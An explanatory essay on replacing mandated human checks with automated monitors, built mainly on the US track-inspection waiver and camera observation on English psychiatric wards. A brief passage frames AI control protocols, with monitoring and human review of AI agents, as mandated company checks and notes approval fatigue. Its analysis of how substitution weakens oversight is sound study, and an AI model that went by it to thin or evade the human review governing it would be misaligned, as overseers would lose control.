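# When automated monitoring is used to justify cutting mandated human checks

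## What is traded when a monitor replaces a required human check?

US federal regulations require railroads to have a qualified person inspect their faster or busier main track twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough to see the track properly. In a December 5 letter to the railroads' trade association, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, allowed railroads to drop one of the two weekly inspections if they run a track geometry measurement system over the same track at least once a month. The system's sensors, mounted on a rail car or locomotive, measure how far apart the rails are and how straight and level they are. They do not measure rotten crossties, blocked drainage or a damaged switch.

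Similar trades arise wherever a rule requires a person to check something on a schedule and a device can now do part of the checking. Examples include nurses observing patients on psychiatric wards, radiologists reading mammograms and mechanics inspecting aircraft. A mandated human check is an inspection, observation or review by a person that a law, a regulator's order, a professional standard or a binding internal rule requires. An automated monitor is a device or program that watches a process and flags or blocks what looks wrong. An institution that installs a monitor can use it to supplement the human check, which continues at its full frequency, or to substitute for some or all of the check, which then happens less often or ends.

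### Who requires the check, and how it shrinks

How hard it is to cut a check depends a good deal on who requires it. A regulator requires the track inspections, and only the regulator can excuse a railroad from them. It can take enforcement action against a railroad that skips them. A professional standard has less force. If a medical body's guideline calls for two radiologists to read every mammogram, a hospital that uses one may have to defend that choice later to a court or an accreditor, but it may not need anyone's permission first. A company can drop its own rule whenever it chooses.

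Railroads are subject to both federal limits and their own, stricter maintenance limits. According to *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021), a study for the rail regulator, a railroad must act immediately when a fault exceeds the federal limit, but has more discretion about when and how to act when the fault exceeds only its own limit.

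Company rules can also govern AI agents, which are AI models that take actions such as running commands or changing files. An AI control protocol is a set procedure of monitoring, restriction and human review, meant to keep an agent safe even if nobody trusts its aims. If a company binds itself to such a protocol, the human review becomes a mandated check, under a rule that the company wrote and can change.

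The open way to reduce a required human check is through a waiver, a regulator's permission to depart from a rule, usually for a set time and on conditions. The 2025 track waiver followed a 60-day comment period and lasts five years. It requires railroads to file monthly reports, which the regulator intends to publish. It also contains a reversion trigger, a measured threshold that automatically restores the full human check when crossed. If the geometry system finds more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 severe defects that would force trains down by two or more speed classes, the railroad must return to the full visits from the next inspection week until the defect rates recover.

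Both of those thresholds count only track geometry faults. A run of failing crossties would not trip the trigger, although the dropped inspection was partly meant to check crossties. Railroads must also report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, and the Federal Railroad Administration can pause the waiver even if a railroad has met every condition. But the agency has to decide to do so, and a train may already have derailed by then.

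An institution can also reduce checking by keeping the number of checks and changing what counts as one. The word "visual" leaves room for this, since a person at a screen is also looking. The track rule mostly prevents it by requiring the inspector to walk the track or ride over it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, would go further. The ride could count as a required visual inspection only for an inspector with no other task aboard, which excludes anyone who operates the geometry system during the run or reads its results.

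A check can also lapse quietly, when people do less of the checking even though the rule and its interpretation stay the same. In a survey by the track workers' union, summarised by France and colleagues, many inspectors said their territory was too large to inspect in the time they had. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread after many harmless ones, is a similar lapse. Lapses are hard to see from outside. Railroads must make a special inspection after a flood, fire or severe storm, but under past enforcement practice they did not have to record it, and the Federal Railroad Administration conceded in 2024 that without records it can be difficult to confirm that the inspection was done.

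### Adding a monitor and cutting a check are separate decisions

A railroad doesn't need a waiver to use a monitor, because the inspection rule allows mechanical, electrical and other devices to "supplement visual inspection". *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a Federal Railroad Administration report to Congress, reports that all of the largest railroads were already using automated inspection without a waiver. The waiver only adds permission to make fewer inspection visits. The relevant comparison is therefore between a monitor with the full visits and a monitor with reduced visits. *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, uses the same comparison.

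Much of the argument for monitors supports using them but doesn't justify cutting human inspections. Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad, told Pennsylvania's Altoona Mirror that the technology finds defects that a routine visual inspection might miss (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). The regulator agrees that when railroads use geometry systems in addition to inspection visits, they find more geometry faults and often find them earlier. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) blurred this distinction by describing the waiver as letting railroads "complement" visual inspections with technology, which they could already do.

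A railroad can also hold a waiver without using it. The track workers' union dates the waiver on Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, from August 2, 2026. In October the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced its visits in the region and was running the automated inspections only as a supplement. Results from that line are therefore evidence about supplementing visits, not reducing them. The Federal Railroad Administration had already noted in its letter that a railroad that does not reduce its visits cannot use its data to show that a reduction is safe.

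The benefits of the cut itself have to justify it. Supporters of the waiver argued, for example, that inspectors who spend less time on the track should suffer fewer injuries, and that railroads could send them to places with higher risk. The regulator treated the claimed benefits of earlier repair, fewer injuries and greater efficiency as unproven, and invited railroads to volunteer the data.

A harder objection to the whole comparison is that an institution may be willing to buy a monitor only if it can save on the human check. In that case, adding the monitor while keeping all the human checks is not a real option, and the choice is between the old arrangement and substitution. The objection is weak for American track, where the monitors are already running, but it could well hold elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to compare substitution with both the old arrangement and a monitor plus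 all the human checks.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a stretch of track has 800 hazards in a given week, and an inspector visits twice and catches half of all the hazards on each visit. The inspector's miss rate, the share of real hazards presented to a checker that the checker fails to flag, is 50%. Assume that misses are independent, so that a hazard missed on the first visit is as likely as any other to be caught on the second. The two visits together then miss 25% of the hazards and catch 75%, or 600 of the 800.

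Now we add a monitor with 25% coverage, meaning it is able to detect 25% of the hazards the check is meant to catch. That is 200 of the 800 hazards, and the monitor catches 90% of those 200. It cannot detect the other 600, however well it works.

| Arrangement | Caught, of the 200 the monitor can detect | Caught, of the 600 it cannot | Caught in all | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two visits, no monitor | 150 | 450 | 600 (75%) | 200 |
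| Two visits and the monitor (supplement) | 195 | 450 | 645 (81%) | 155 |
| One visit and the monitor (substitute) | 190 | 300 | 490 (61%) | 310 |

Substituting the monitor for human checks leaves twice as many hazards on the track as adding it to them, and more than having no monitor at all. Yet among the 200 hazards of the kind the monitor can detect, the number caught rises from 150 to 190. A manager who counts only these hazards will see an improvement in a week when the total number caught fell by 110.

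How good would the monitor have to be? Write *p* for the share of hazards one visit catches, *c* for the monitor's coverage, and *s* for the share it catches of the hazards it can detect. The monitor then catches *cs* of all hazards. Two visits miss (1 − *p*)² of the total. One visit and the monitor miss (1 − *p*)(1 − *cs*). The two are equal when *cs* = *p*, which gives the break-even coverage:

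*c* = *p* / *s* = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56%

The monitor must catch as large a share of all hazards as the visit it replaces. At 56% coverage, the swap only preserves the old 75%.

Keeping both visits and adding the monitor misses (1 − *p*)²(1 − *cs*) of hazards. This is always less than one visit and the monitor would miss, unless a visit catches nothing or the monitor catches everything, so there is no useful break-even point between the two arrangements. On these assumptions, anyone who prefers replacing a visit to adding the monitor needs a reason other than the number of hazards caught, such as money or injuries to inspectors.

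The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and independence is the most doubtful of them. The more hazards the monitor and the person both miss, the less it helps to have both. In the best case for the monitor, everything it finds is something the remaining visit would have missed. One visit and the monitor then catch 72.5%, still slightly short of the old 75%, and the break-even coverage drops to about 28%. In the worst case, the monitor finds only what the visit finds anyway, so the total is 50% and the break-even coverage rises to about 83%. Real geometry systems partly resemble the best case. France and colleagues note that they detect deviations too slight for the eye and faults that appear only under the weight of a train.

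Misses can overlap between the two visits too. The same inspector, in the same vehicle and the same light, may miss the same hazard twice. If the second visit catches only what the first one caught, the two visits together catch 50% of hazards rather than 75%. Dropping one then loses nothing, and replacing it with the monitor raises the catch to 61%. This seems to be the best argument for cutting a check, and whether it holds is a factual question about each check.

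Severity also matters, because the table counts a loose bolt and a washed-out roadbed as one hazard each. If the hazards the monitor covers do on average 3.75 times as much harm as the rest, the swap prevents as much harm as the old arrangement, even at 25% coverage. That is plausible for track. The Federal Railroad Administration chose geometry systems for its test programs because they could potentially reduce derailments caused by bad track geometry.

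Published coverage figures need care for the same reason. The Altoona Mirror reported that the track workers' union, whose members make the visits, says automated inspection can detect 26% of track defects. France and colleagues list 21 categories of defect in the federal standards, and five of them, or 24%, concern geometry. The share of categories can differ from the share of actual defects, because some categories may be more common than others, and both can differ from the share of harm. Coverage also changes as devices improve. In 2023 some railroads were using cameras and lasers to image the track structure, though the regulator did not yet consider such newer systems proven to be as accurate or reliable as the required visits.

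The inspector may also be catching far fewer than half of the hazards, since inspectors look for all 21 categories at once and are often short of time. If a visit catches only 20% of hazards, two visits catch 36%, and one visit with the monitor catches 38%, so replacing a visit with the monitor is slightly better. Keeping both visits and adding the monitor would catch 50%. A seeded test, in which someone places a known hazard in the workflow, can measure how often a checker catches it. If the inspector does badly, the railroad could still improve the inspections rather than replace them. France and colleagues suggest smaller territories or more inspectors where the workload is too high.

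Supplementing human checks with a monitor can still weaken them through automation complacency, when people check less well because they rely on an automated system, and this would lower *p*. In the example, a drop from 50% to 43% in the share of hazards each visit catches would erase the whole gain from adding the monitor.

Finally, the example covers only one week, but a hazard missed that week is still there the next. If visits are evenly spaced and each catches half of the hazards present, a hazard the monitor can't detect lasts about five days on average with twice-weekly visits and about ten and a half days with weekly visits, and trains run over it until it is found. The example also favors the monitor by assuming it runs every week, when the real waiver requires one run a month.

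### What an inspector does besides finding listed defects

Inspectors do more on a visit than detect hazards, the only function considered so far, and a rule about how often to visit doesn't mention this other work. The Volpe Center (2021), the US transport department's research centre, points out that "visual" inspectors use several senses. Those who ride over the track also note how it feels, including unusual bumps. Staff at three passenger railroads told France and colleagues that inspectors notice trees that may fall onto the line and recognise spots where several faults, each within its limit, add up to a danger. Over time, inspectors also get to know their territory and where it tends to go wrong, such as at curves, at road crossings and near water.

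These accounts come from people inside the industry, and the study was not designed to rank people against machines. According to the study, inspectors also often make minor repairs while they are out, which fixes those faults on the spot but leaves less time to look for others.

An inspector's visit also links finding a fault to acting on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an inspector who finds a deviation must start remedial action immediately. Under the waiver, the railroad's deadline starts only after a qualified person has reviewed the geometry data. The railroad must then act on severe defects immediately and on the others within 24 hours. The Federal Railroad Administration asks for the review to happen "promptly" but doesn't set a number of hours.

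Cutting visits may make the remaining ones less effective. In *Human-Automation Teaming in Track Inspection*, France-Peterson, Multer and Melnik (2023) warn about designs that automate as much as possible and leave people to manage the rest. Those people can lose their skills, and they may have to step in unexpectedly without a good grasp of the situation. Nobody has shown that this happens to a track inspector who goes out once a week instead of twice, but that inspector does have half as many chances to learn the territory. The invented example assumed that the remaining visit would still catch 50% of the hazards. If that fell to 40%, the visit and the monitor together would catch about 54%, down from 61%.

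## What happened when US railroads asked to inspect track less often?

The inspection schedule that railroads want to relax dates from October 1971, when the Federal Railroad Administration published its first track safety standards. The standards sort track into classes by how fast trains may run on it. Slow, lightly used main track needs one visual inspection a week. Faster track needs two, with at least one calendar day between them. So does slower track that carries passengers or more than 10 million gross tons a year.

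On these visits the inspector checks the crossties, the fasteners that hold the rails to them, the bars that join lengths of rail, the switches, the ballast (the bed of crushed stone) and the drainage. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that opposes the change, quotes an inspector at the freight railroad CSX who also lists broken rails, washouts and rails that have pulled apart (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026).

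A track geometry system measures only the position of the rails, but far more accurately than a person can. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, a November 2021 report to Congress, the system measures the distance between the rails to within four hundredths of an inch. An inspector on foot with good hand tools might get within a sixteenth of an inch, but more likely an eighth, and an inspector riding over the track can easily see only the larger deviations. Computers on the train record each fault's location and send reports to a data center, where staff check them before passing them to repair crews.

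The system can't directly detect problems with ties, joint bars, switches, crossings, drainage or vegetation, and it can't detect any problems on track it doesn't run over. Another CSX inspector told the World Socialist Web Site that dispatchers send the measuring trains down the same tracks every time and never send them down two of the tracks in his territory. Under the 2025 waiver, a main track without a monthly geometry run shouldn't qualify for fewer human inspections, so whether his complaint matters depends on enforcement.

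### Test programs and the first waivers

Some commuter railroads had traded visual inspections for geometry-car runs long before the freight railroads asked to. Under waivers, the oldest from 1974, New Jersey Transit, Philadelphia's SEPTA and the Long Island Rail Road inspected track visually once a week and ran a geometry car, with a crew aboard, every three months. Only the Long Island Rail Road still has such a waiver. The Federal Railroad Administration has handled these waivers separately because commuter railroads' equipment and operations are very different from those of freight railroads, so the longest experience with weekly inspection seems to have played little part in the freight dispute.

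In September 2018, the regulator approved a test program on about 1,348 miles of track belonging to BNSF, one of the largest US freight railroads. Five other big railroads followed with their own programs. In the first phase of each program, federal inspectors made baseline visual inspections. In later phases, the railroad ran the geometry system more often and could make fewer visual inspections, but only after it had met set safety measures in the previous phase. Federal staff also compared the railroads' data with data from the agency's own geometry cars and checked reported defects in person. The regulator approved all six programs without first asking for public comment, and promised to ask in future.

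The railroads had planned test programs of 12 to 18 months, but all of them overran, lasting between 18 and 32 months. By November 2021, track geometry had caused no derailments on the test track. That is mildly reassuring about geometry, but we can't infer much from it about ties or switches.

In July 2020, while its test program was still running, BNSF asked to use the new schedule on its whole network. The regulator refused to approve the whole network, citing differences in weather, geography and operations. BNSF's program was the first to finish, in January 2021. As it ended, the regulator granted a waiver for the test track and for BNSF's 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles, and wrote that BNSF could expand to more track if it met certain conditions. In June 2021 BNSF asked to add another 4,717 miles, mostly its route between Chicago and Seattle.

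Three months later, an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track in Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers and injuring 49 other people. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a policy statement from the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, reports that federal accident investigators blamed bad track conditions and concluded that automated inspection should supplement human inspection.

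The regulator rejected BNSF's request in March 2022 and a similar one from Norfolk Southern that year. It told BNSF that an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was working out how to fit automated inspection into the rules, and that it didn't want to cut that work short for individual railroads.

### The court rulings and the burden of proof

BNSF sued, and in March 2023 the Fifth Circuit threw out the refusal because the regulator had "barely articulated any basis" for it. The court gave the regulator a hundred days to decide again, and said BNSF's use of the earlier waiver appeared to be "an unqualified success". In June 2023 the regulator refused again, with a longer explanation. It wanted the committee to finish its work first, said BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and was not satisfied with how BNSF had used its existing waiver.

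That August the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that visual inspections remain necessary because no combination of available technologies can detect every defect in the federal standards. In October it presented its analysis of the test programs to the committee's working group. It concluded that the data showed potential safety benefits from *using* geometry systems, and that a fuller assessment would need more use and study. The committee closed the task in March 2024 without reaching agreement, which removed the agency's main reason for making BNSF wait.

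In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed the second refusal and ordered the regulator to expand the waiver. Among other things, the court held that the regulator had applied the wrong test by asking BNSF to show that the waiver would improve safety. The law allows the regulator to waive a safety rule if the waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety".

The difference matters most when nobody knows whether dropping a visit leads to more derailments. The railroad would then lose if it had to show an improvement. If it must show only that the cut is consistent with safety, it still has to make a case, but the regulator needs a reason to refuse beyond the lack of a demonstrated improvement, and a court can test that reason. The judges did not say whether a cut that made track slightly less safe could still be "consistent with" safety, and the answer could matter a great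 deal.

The ruling also shifted the burden in a second way. The regulator had pointed to the faults a geometry system can't detect. BNSF replied that the visual inspections still required under its waiver would catch some of them, and that the agency had weighed the same concerns in January 2021 and granted the waiver anyway. The court agreed that the agency could not ignore its earlier reasoning. The regulator had granted the waiver as a cautious way to gather evidence, and now had to argue its way out of it. An agency lawyer might well conclude that it is safer never to grant a first waiver, or at least never to promise a second.

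The order itself was narrower, binding only BNSF and the agency for the life of that waiver. It rested on the sentence about conditions that "will allow BNSF to expand". Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was badly reasoned but would have sent the question back to the regulator. He read the sentence as permission to apply again, not as a guarantee. He also accepted the agency's argument that it could not fully judge BNSF's performance, because BNSF had not cut its visual inspections to the level the waiver permitted. He added that any harm from fewer inspections could take years to appear.

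When the Federal Railroad Administration proposed making geometry runs compulsory in October 2024, it still held that a geometry system "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". The proposal would have required at least three runs a year on most main track, in addition to all existing inspections. Railroads would have had to repair a defect or limit train speeds within an hour of detecting it. The agency estimated that they would need 94 more maintenance workers to act that fast.

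### What the 2025 waiver changed

Six months later, in April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for a waiver for all its members. The regulator granted part of the request that December and opened the waiver to any railroad, including commuter lines.

| Term | What the association requested | What the waiver allows |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
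| Inspector passes over each main track itself | Once a month | Once every two weeks, as before |
| Geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Return to full visits | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |
| Time to act on a severe defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Time to act on other geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |

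The railroads had asked to go from about nine required visits a month to two, and the Federal Railroad Administration allowed about four. The agency chose weekly visits because that was the most common reduced schedule in the test programs, and it wanted to see that schedule "demonstrated widely" before considering fewer visits.

The waiver has fourteen conditions. The first five deal with preparation. A railroad must give 30 days' notice, file the previous month's inspection records, train its staff, supply technical data on request and use equipment that meets the federal standard for high-speed track. It must also name the stretches of track it will include, and it can't change that list for a year. The stated reason for keeping the list unchanged is consistent data, but the rule also stops a railroad from dropping a bad stretch mid-year to make its figures look better.

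Condition 6 requires the monthly geometry run on all main track and sidings, but not on crossovers or the diverging routes at switches. Condition 7 cuts inspection visits to once a week. Condition 8 treats a reported fault as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and finds an error, and it requires someone to go out and measure the fault.

Under Condition 9, track goes back to two visits if it averages more than 2.0 defects or 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles. The railroad may pool its track into groups of its own choosing and calculate one average for each, and only a group that exceeds a limit goes back to two visits. The regulator's letter forbids one way of gaming the average. What counts as a defect depends on the permitted speed, so a railroad could remove many faults from the count by posting a blanket speed restriction just before the geometry run, then lift it afterwards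 without repairing anything. The letter encourages restrictions that stay in place until the track is repaired.

Conditions 10 to 12 cover reports. Each month a railroad must report the defects that people and machines found, the inspections it missed, every derailment, and how much it actually reduced its visits. The size of that reduction was often unclear in the test program data. An annual report must compare the track with its condition just before the waiver began.

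The last two conditions apply to the voluntary data on the benefits the association had claimed. The regulator will disregard injury figures that aren't connected to the visits, such as a fall in injuries among train crews. After the first year, it will decide whether to allow a further cut.

### What the defect figures measure

The industry's case relies heavily on comparing how many defects each method finds. BNSF told the Fifth Circuit that visual inspection found 0.01 defects per 100 miles while its automated system found 4.54. According to the court, the regulator found that the system identified 200 defects for every one identified by visual inspection. *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favors the technology, puts the ratio in some pilots at more than ten to one.

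The track workers' union, BMWED, reports nearly the reverse. According to its letter *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), human inspectors found about 3,573 defects in the first month of reports under the new waiver, nearly eight times as many as the roughly 454 found by automated systems.

Both sides can be right, because they seem to be counting different kinds of defects. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports CSX's figures for April 2026, before the railroad joined the waiver. Inspectors found 252 defects over 56,989 miles of visual inspection (0.44 per 100 miles), none of them geometry defects. The geometry systems found 60 geometry defects over 26,730 miles (0.22 per 100 miles). Visual inspection therefore looks better than the geometry systems when all defects are counted, and worse when only geometry defects are. BNSF's figure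 of 0.01 is so far below CSX's 0.44 that it almost certainly covers only geometry defects.

According to the tally on BMWED's page about automated inspection, the records Union Pacific and BNSF filed when they joined the waiver show a similar division.

| Railroad | Defects inspectors found | Of these, geometry | Defects the geometry system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
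| CSX (April 2026) | 252 | 0 | 60 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the union's best-known claim, that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. If we assume that people and machines never reported the same fault, geometry defects made up about 11% of all the defects found on BNSF, 8% on Union Pacific and 19% on CSX. The same page also gives another version of the claim, that 74% of the defects *inspectors* find are of kinds the system can't detect. In the filings of BNSF and Union Pacific, that share is about 98%. *Fewer Eyes Mean More Derailments*, from another rail union, SMART-TD, puts the share missed at 73% and links it to derailments. The 26% is probably a share of defect categories or of accident causes. As a share of the defects found, it overstates how much the machines detect.

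These figures don't measure harm. A geometry fault may well be more dangerous than a typical worn tie or loose fastener, and railroads reported more than $191.6 million in damage from geometry-caused accidents between 2014 and 2023. Surprisingly, though, inspectors on BNSF found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while the geometry system found 10. The reason isn't clear, but it may be that inspectors pass more often and so reach fast-developing faults first. If so, frequent visits matter even for the faults the machine measures best, and a monthly geometry run is a poor replacement for them.

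According to railroad officials, CSX inspectors who went out to verify the automated system's reported defects also could not find 33% of them. Some may have been false alarms, while others may have been faults too slight to detect with hand tools or visible only under the weight of a train.

### Falling geometry defects and the cut in visits

The industry's other main evidence is that geometry defects fell where railroads ran the systems often. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that defects fell 63% on BNSF's route between Chicago and Los Angeles, and nearly fivefold on a Norfolk Southern division in Virginia and Ohio. Leffler, in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, quotes a spokesman for the railroads' association as saying the technology has cut geometry defects by 90% "in some cases".

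These falls are good news, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. A railroad that measures its track more often finds and repairs more faults, so fewer remain. But that is an effect of adding the monitor. To support the cut, the figures would have to show the effect of less frequent human inspections, and they can't, for two reasons.

One problem is that geometry defects are the wrong thing to measure. If inspectors find only one geometry fault for every 454 that the system finds, as BNSF's figures imply, then halving their visits could hardly change the number of geometry faults. The geometry rate might still fall by 63% with no visits at all. The higher that ratio is, the less useful the geometry rate is for judging the cut. Harm from fewer visits would show up in rotten ties, cracked joint bars and damaged switches that went longer without repair.

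Several of the railroads in the test programs never went below the required two human inspections a week, even though they had permission. CSX ran its program for 32 months and, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, "did not attempt" to go below two. Reaching a program's last phase didn't necessarily mean that a railroad had cut inspections as far as that phase allowed. BNSF cut more than most but, as Judge Graves noted, not to the permitted level. The drops in defects on this track are therefore partly, and on some railroads entirely, the result of automated monitoring combined with the full schedule of human inspections.

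BNSF has run thousands of miles of busy track with fewer required inspection visits since 2021, and defenders of the waiver argue that somebody should have noticed by now if weekly or fortnightly inspection were seriously dangerous. The regulator, which receives BNSF's monthly reports, wrote in 2025 that it had seen no problem with how quickly BNSF dealt with geometry defects. This deserves some weight, but outsiders have had little chance to check it. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a union federation, complained in *TTD Urges FRA To Deny BNSF Request to Waive Track Inspection Requirements* (2025) that little or no performance data from the BNSF waiver was public, and that the regulator had not produced the records BMWED had requested under freedom of information law. The federation opposes any cut in inspections, but it preferred the new national waiver to BNSF's old one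 because the new one requires published reports.

### The 2026 roll-out

Union Pacific began operating under the national waiver on March 29, 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track. BMWED (2026) reported that BNSF had been running on a time-limited extension of its old waiver. BNSF moved its southern territory to the new waiver on April 5 and scheduled its northern territory for July 5. Together, the two territories have nearly 24,000 miles of track. BMWED says it has confirmation that both railroads cut visual inspections to one a week where the waiver was in effect by spring. CSX set a start date of July 1 for 4,516 miles, including most of its lines along the Interstate 95 corridor. Norfolk Southern followed in August. The union estimated that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track from July.

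The first monthly reports are the earliest public data on track where visits fell, but they are available mainly through BMWED's summaries, whose totals don't match. The union's web page lists 2,560 human-found defects for BNSF's southern territory and about 610 for Union Pacific, or roughly 3,170 in total, while its June letter gives 3,573. For automated systems, the page's figures add up to 247, while the letter gives 454. The union doesn't explain the differences. In both sources, people found far more defects than machines did, but that was already true before the cut.

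A before-and-after comparison would be more useful. Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the records it filed before the waiver and about 610 in the waiver's first month, a fall of about 5% while the required visits halved. If faults appear at a steady rate and stay in the track until somebody finds them, inspectors will eventually report about as many per month with one visit a week as with two, but trains will run over the faults for longer before they are found. We would therefore expect a stable count whether the cut is harmless or not. BNSF's figures would be even harder to interpret, since part of its network was already under the old waiver before the new one began.

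Railroads didn't always keep up with the geometry runs either. In the first month, BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific more than 100, according to BMWED. Track that gets neither its monthly run nor its second weekly visit is inspected less than under the 1971 schedule. The union also says the regulator had to check that railroads didn't apply the reduced schedule to untested track.

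Three Union Pacific routes went over the limit for severe defects in that month. The waiver requires each group over the limit to return to two visits a week, but BMWED doesn't report whether the railroad did this. The limit's effect depends heavily on how a railroad groups its track. Union Pacific divided its track into ten groups, averaging about 220 miles each. One severe defect in 220 miles of testing is a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit, so a single defect is enough to require a return to two visits a week. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into one group. At the mileage it tested in April, it could have had 26 severe defects in the month and stayed within the limit; it had one. Its ordinary geometry defects could have risen almost ninefold without requiring any additional visits. A large group gives a steadier average, and CSX's track may be in good condition,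 but a local problem on one subdivision will barely change the group's average.

CSX also declined to collect data on earlier repair, injuries and efficiency. Collecting it was voluntary, so the waiver still applies. The regulator will therefore get no evidence from CSX on the benefits that the railroads' association cited when it asked for fewer inspections.

Derailments are the most important outcome and the hardest to interpret this early. Union Pacific reported three on its 2,200 miles of waiver track in little more than a month, and BNSF's first report left out derailments altogether. Union Pacific's count can't be compared directly with ordinary federal statistics, because railroads must report every derailment under the waiver, however minor, while the federal statistics include only those above a damage threshold, which was $11,200 in 2021. BMWED's letter also doesn't give the causes,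 so we can't tell whether a second weekly inspection could have prevented any of the three.

Norfolk Southern's line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, had four derailments in 2026. According to the Altoona Mirror, two of them, on August 11 and October 23, came after the waiver took effect. But the railroad says it has not reduced its visual inspections on that line. If that is right, the derailments are no evidence about the effect of cutting inspections. Someone who knew only the waiver's start date would wrongly count the two later ones against it, so the monthly figure for how far inspection visits actually fell is important.

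The unions have turned to Congress. The Secure Tracks Act, which has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, would write the twice-weekly inspection into law, and by June 2026 supporters had added a similar amendment to a House transportation bill. Amendment text from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee goes further and would reverse the burden of proof that the Fifth Circuit had set. It would forbid any waiver whose "alternative inspection, detection, or monitoring method" fails to detect every condition that federal rules recognize as unsafe. No automated system could pass that test today, given what the regulator told Congress in 2023. A railroad might reply that its method combines the monthly run with the weekly visit, and that an inspector who comes once a week still looks for all of those conditions.

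## What happened when psychiatric wards began checking patients by camera?

English psychiatric hospitals needed no waiver to start checking patients by camera, whereas US railroads had to ask a regulator before they could inspect track less often. On paper, the hospitals did not cut any checks. Staff still had to observe each patient at least once an hour, but on some wards they could now do it from a screen.

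The camera system, Oxevision, is made by Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. According to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*, half of England's mental health trusts have used it. A trust is a public body that runs a group of National Health Service (NHS) hospitals.

### What a nurse learns at the door

Staff must observe everyone on a mental health ward at least once an hour, day and night, according to Oxford Health's patient leaflet *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*. They observe higher-risk patients more often and stay with some patients constantly. Each trust sets the details in its own observation policy, so the check is a binding internal rule, backed by national standards and guidance.

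Jill Archibald, a consultant mental health nurse, explained the purpose of these checks to the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex. She said an observation "tells us where somebody was at what time", while nurses learn how patients are by engaging with them. A nurse should help a patient who has stopped eating with food and drink, and comfort one who is very distressed. Archibald agreed with a suggestion from the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, that engagement involves more than noting that someone is breathing and seems well. A nurse in the room can also act on a problem straight away, much as track inspectors make minor repairs on their rounds.

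Not every visit achieves this. At three in the morning, a nurse who looks in on a sleeping patient learns little except that the patient is there and breathing, and may wake them. When Oxford Health prepared its first trial of Oxevision, in six rooms of a men's ward in 2017, it noted that ordinary observations can disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patients and staff, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). For a patient who is asleep, a camera could plausibly provide the same information with less disturbance. But a patient who is lying still may be awake, and a nurse in the doorway has a better chance of noticing that.

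### What the camera detects

Oxevision uses an infrared camera in the bedroom to locate the patient and measure their pulse and breathing rate. The camera runs continuously while the system is on, but at Oxford Health staff can open the video only to take a reading or respond to an alert. They see 15 seconds of silent video, which is clear for a reading and blurred for an alert. If they need more information, they must go to the room.

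At Oxford Health, the system alerts staff when a patient has spent a long time in the bathroom or close to the bedroom door, when someone else enters the room, and when the patient leaves it at night. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Oxehealth Procedure* (2024) warns staff that the system sends no alert when a patient's pulse or breathing changes. It also sends none when a patient stops moving, except in the suites that hold people for emergency assessment under section 136 of the Mental Health Act. The BBC's description of the alerts as a response to "signs of distress or abnormal activity" is therefore too broad for at least this trust.

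If a patient on an ordinary ward in that trust stops breathing in bed, no alarm sounds. Staff find out only when somebody takes a reading or goes to the room. The alerts supplement human checks by covering risky places and movements between the hourly observations, when nobody would otherwise be watching. But the spot readings let staff do the hourly check without going to the room. Each reading taken instead of a visit replaces an in-person check, even though the ward still records an observation.

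### How an "assistive tool" became a way to do the check

The first national guidance on these cameras followed a complaint at Camden and Islington, a London trust that had tried the system on a 12-bed women's ward. Some patients objected to having a camera in their bedroom, and the trust later accepted that their concerns were valid. A forum of mental health nursing directors then set up a working group, whose members included six directors, a patient representative, a carer representative and Oxehealth's UK managing director. The group excluded the company from some sensitive discussions.

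*Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), written for that group, called the cameras "assistive tools" that should not replace nursing interventions, therapeutic engagement or the visible presence of staff. A ward could follow this apparent ban on substitution and still do the 3 a.m. check by camera, because nobody engages with a sleeping patient and staff can be visible on a ward without opening every bedroom door.

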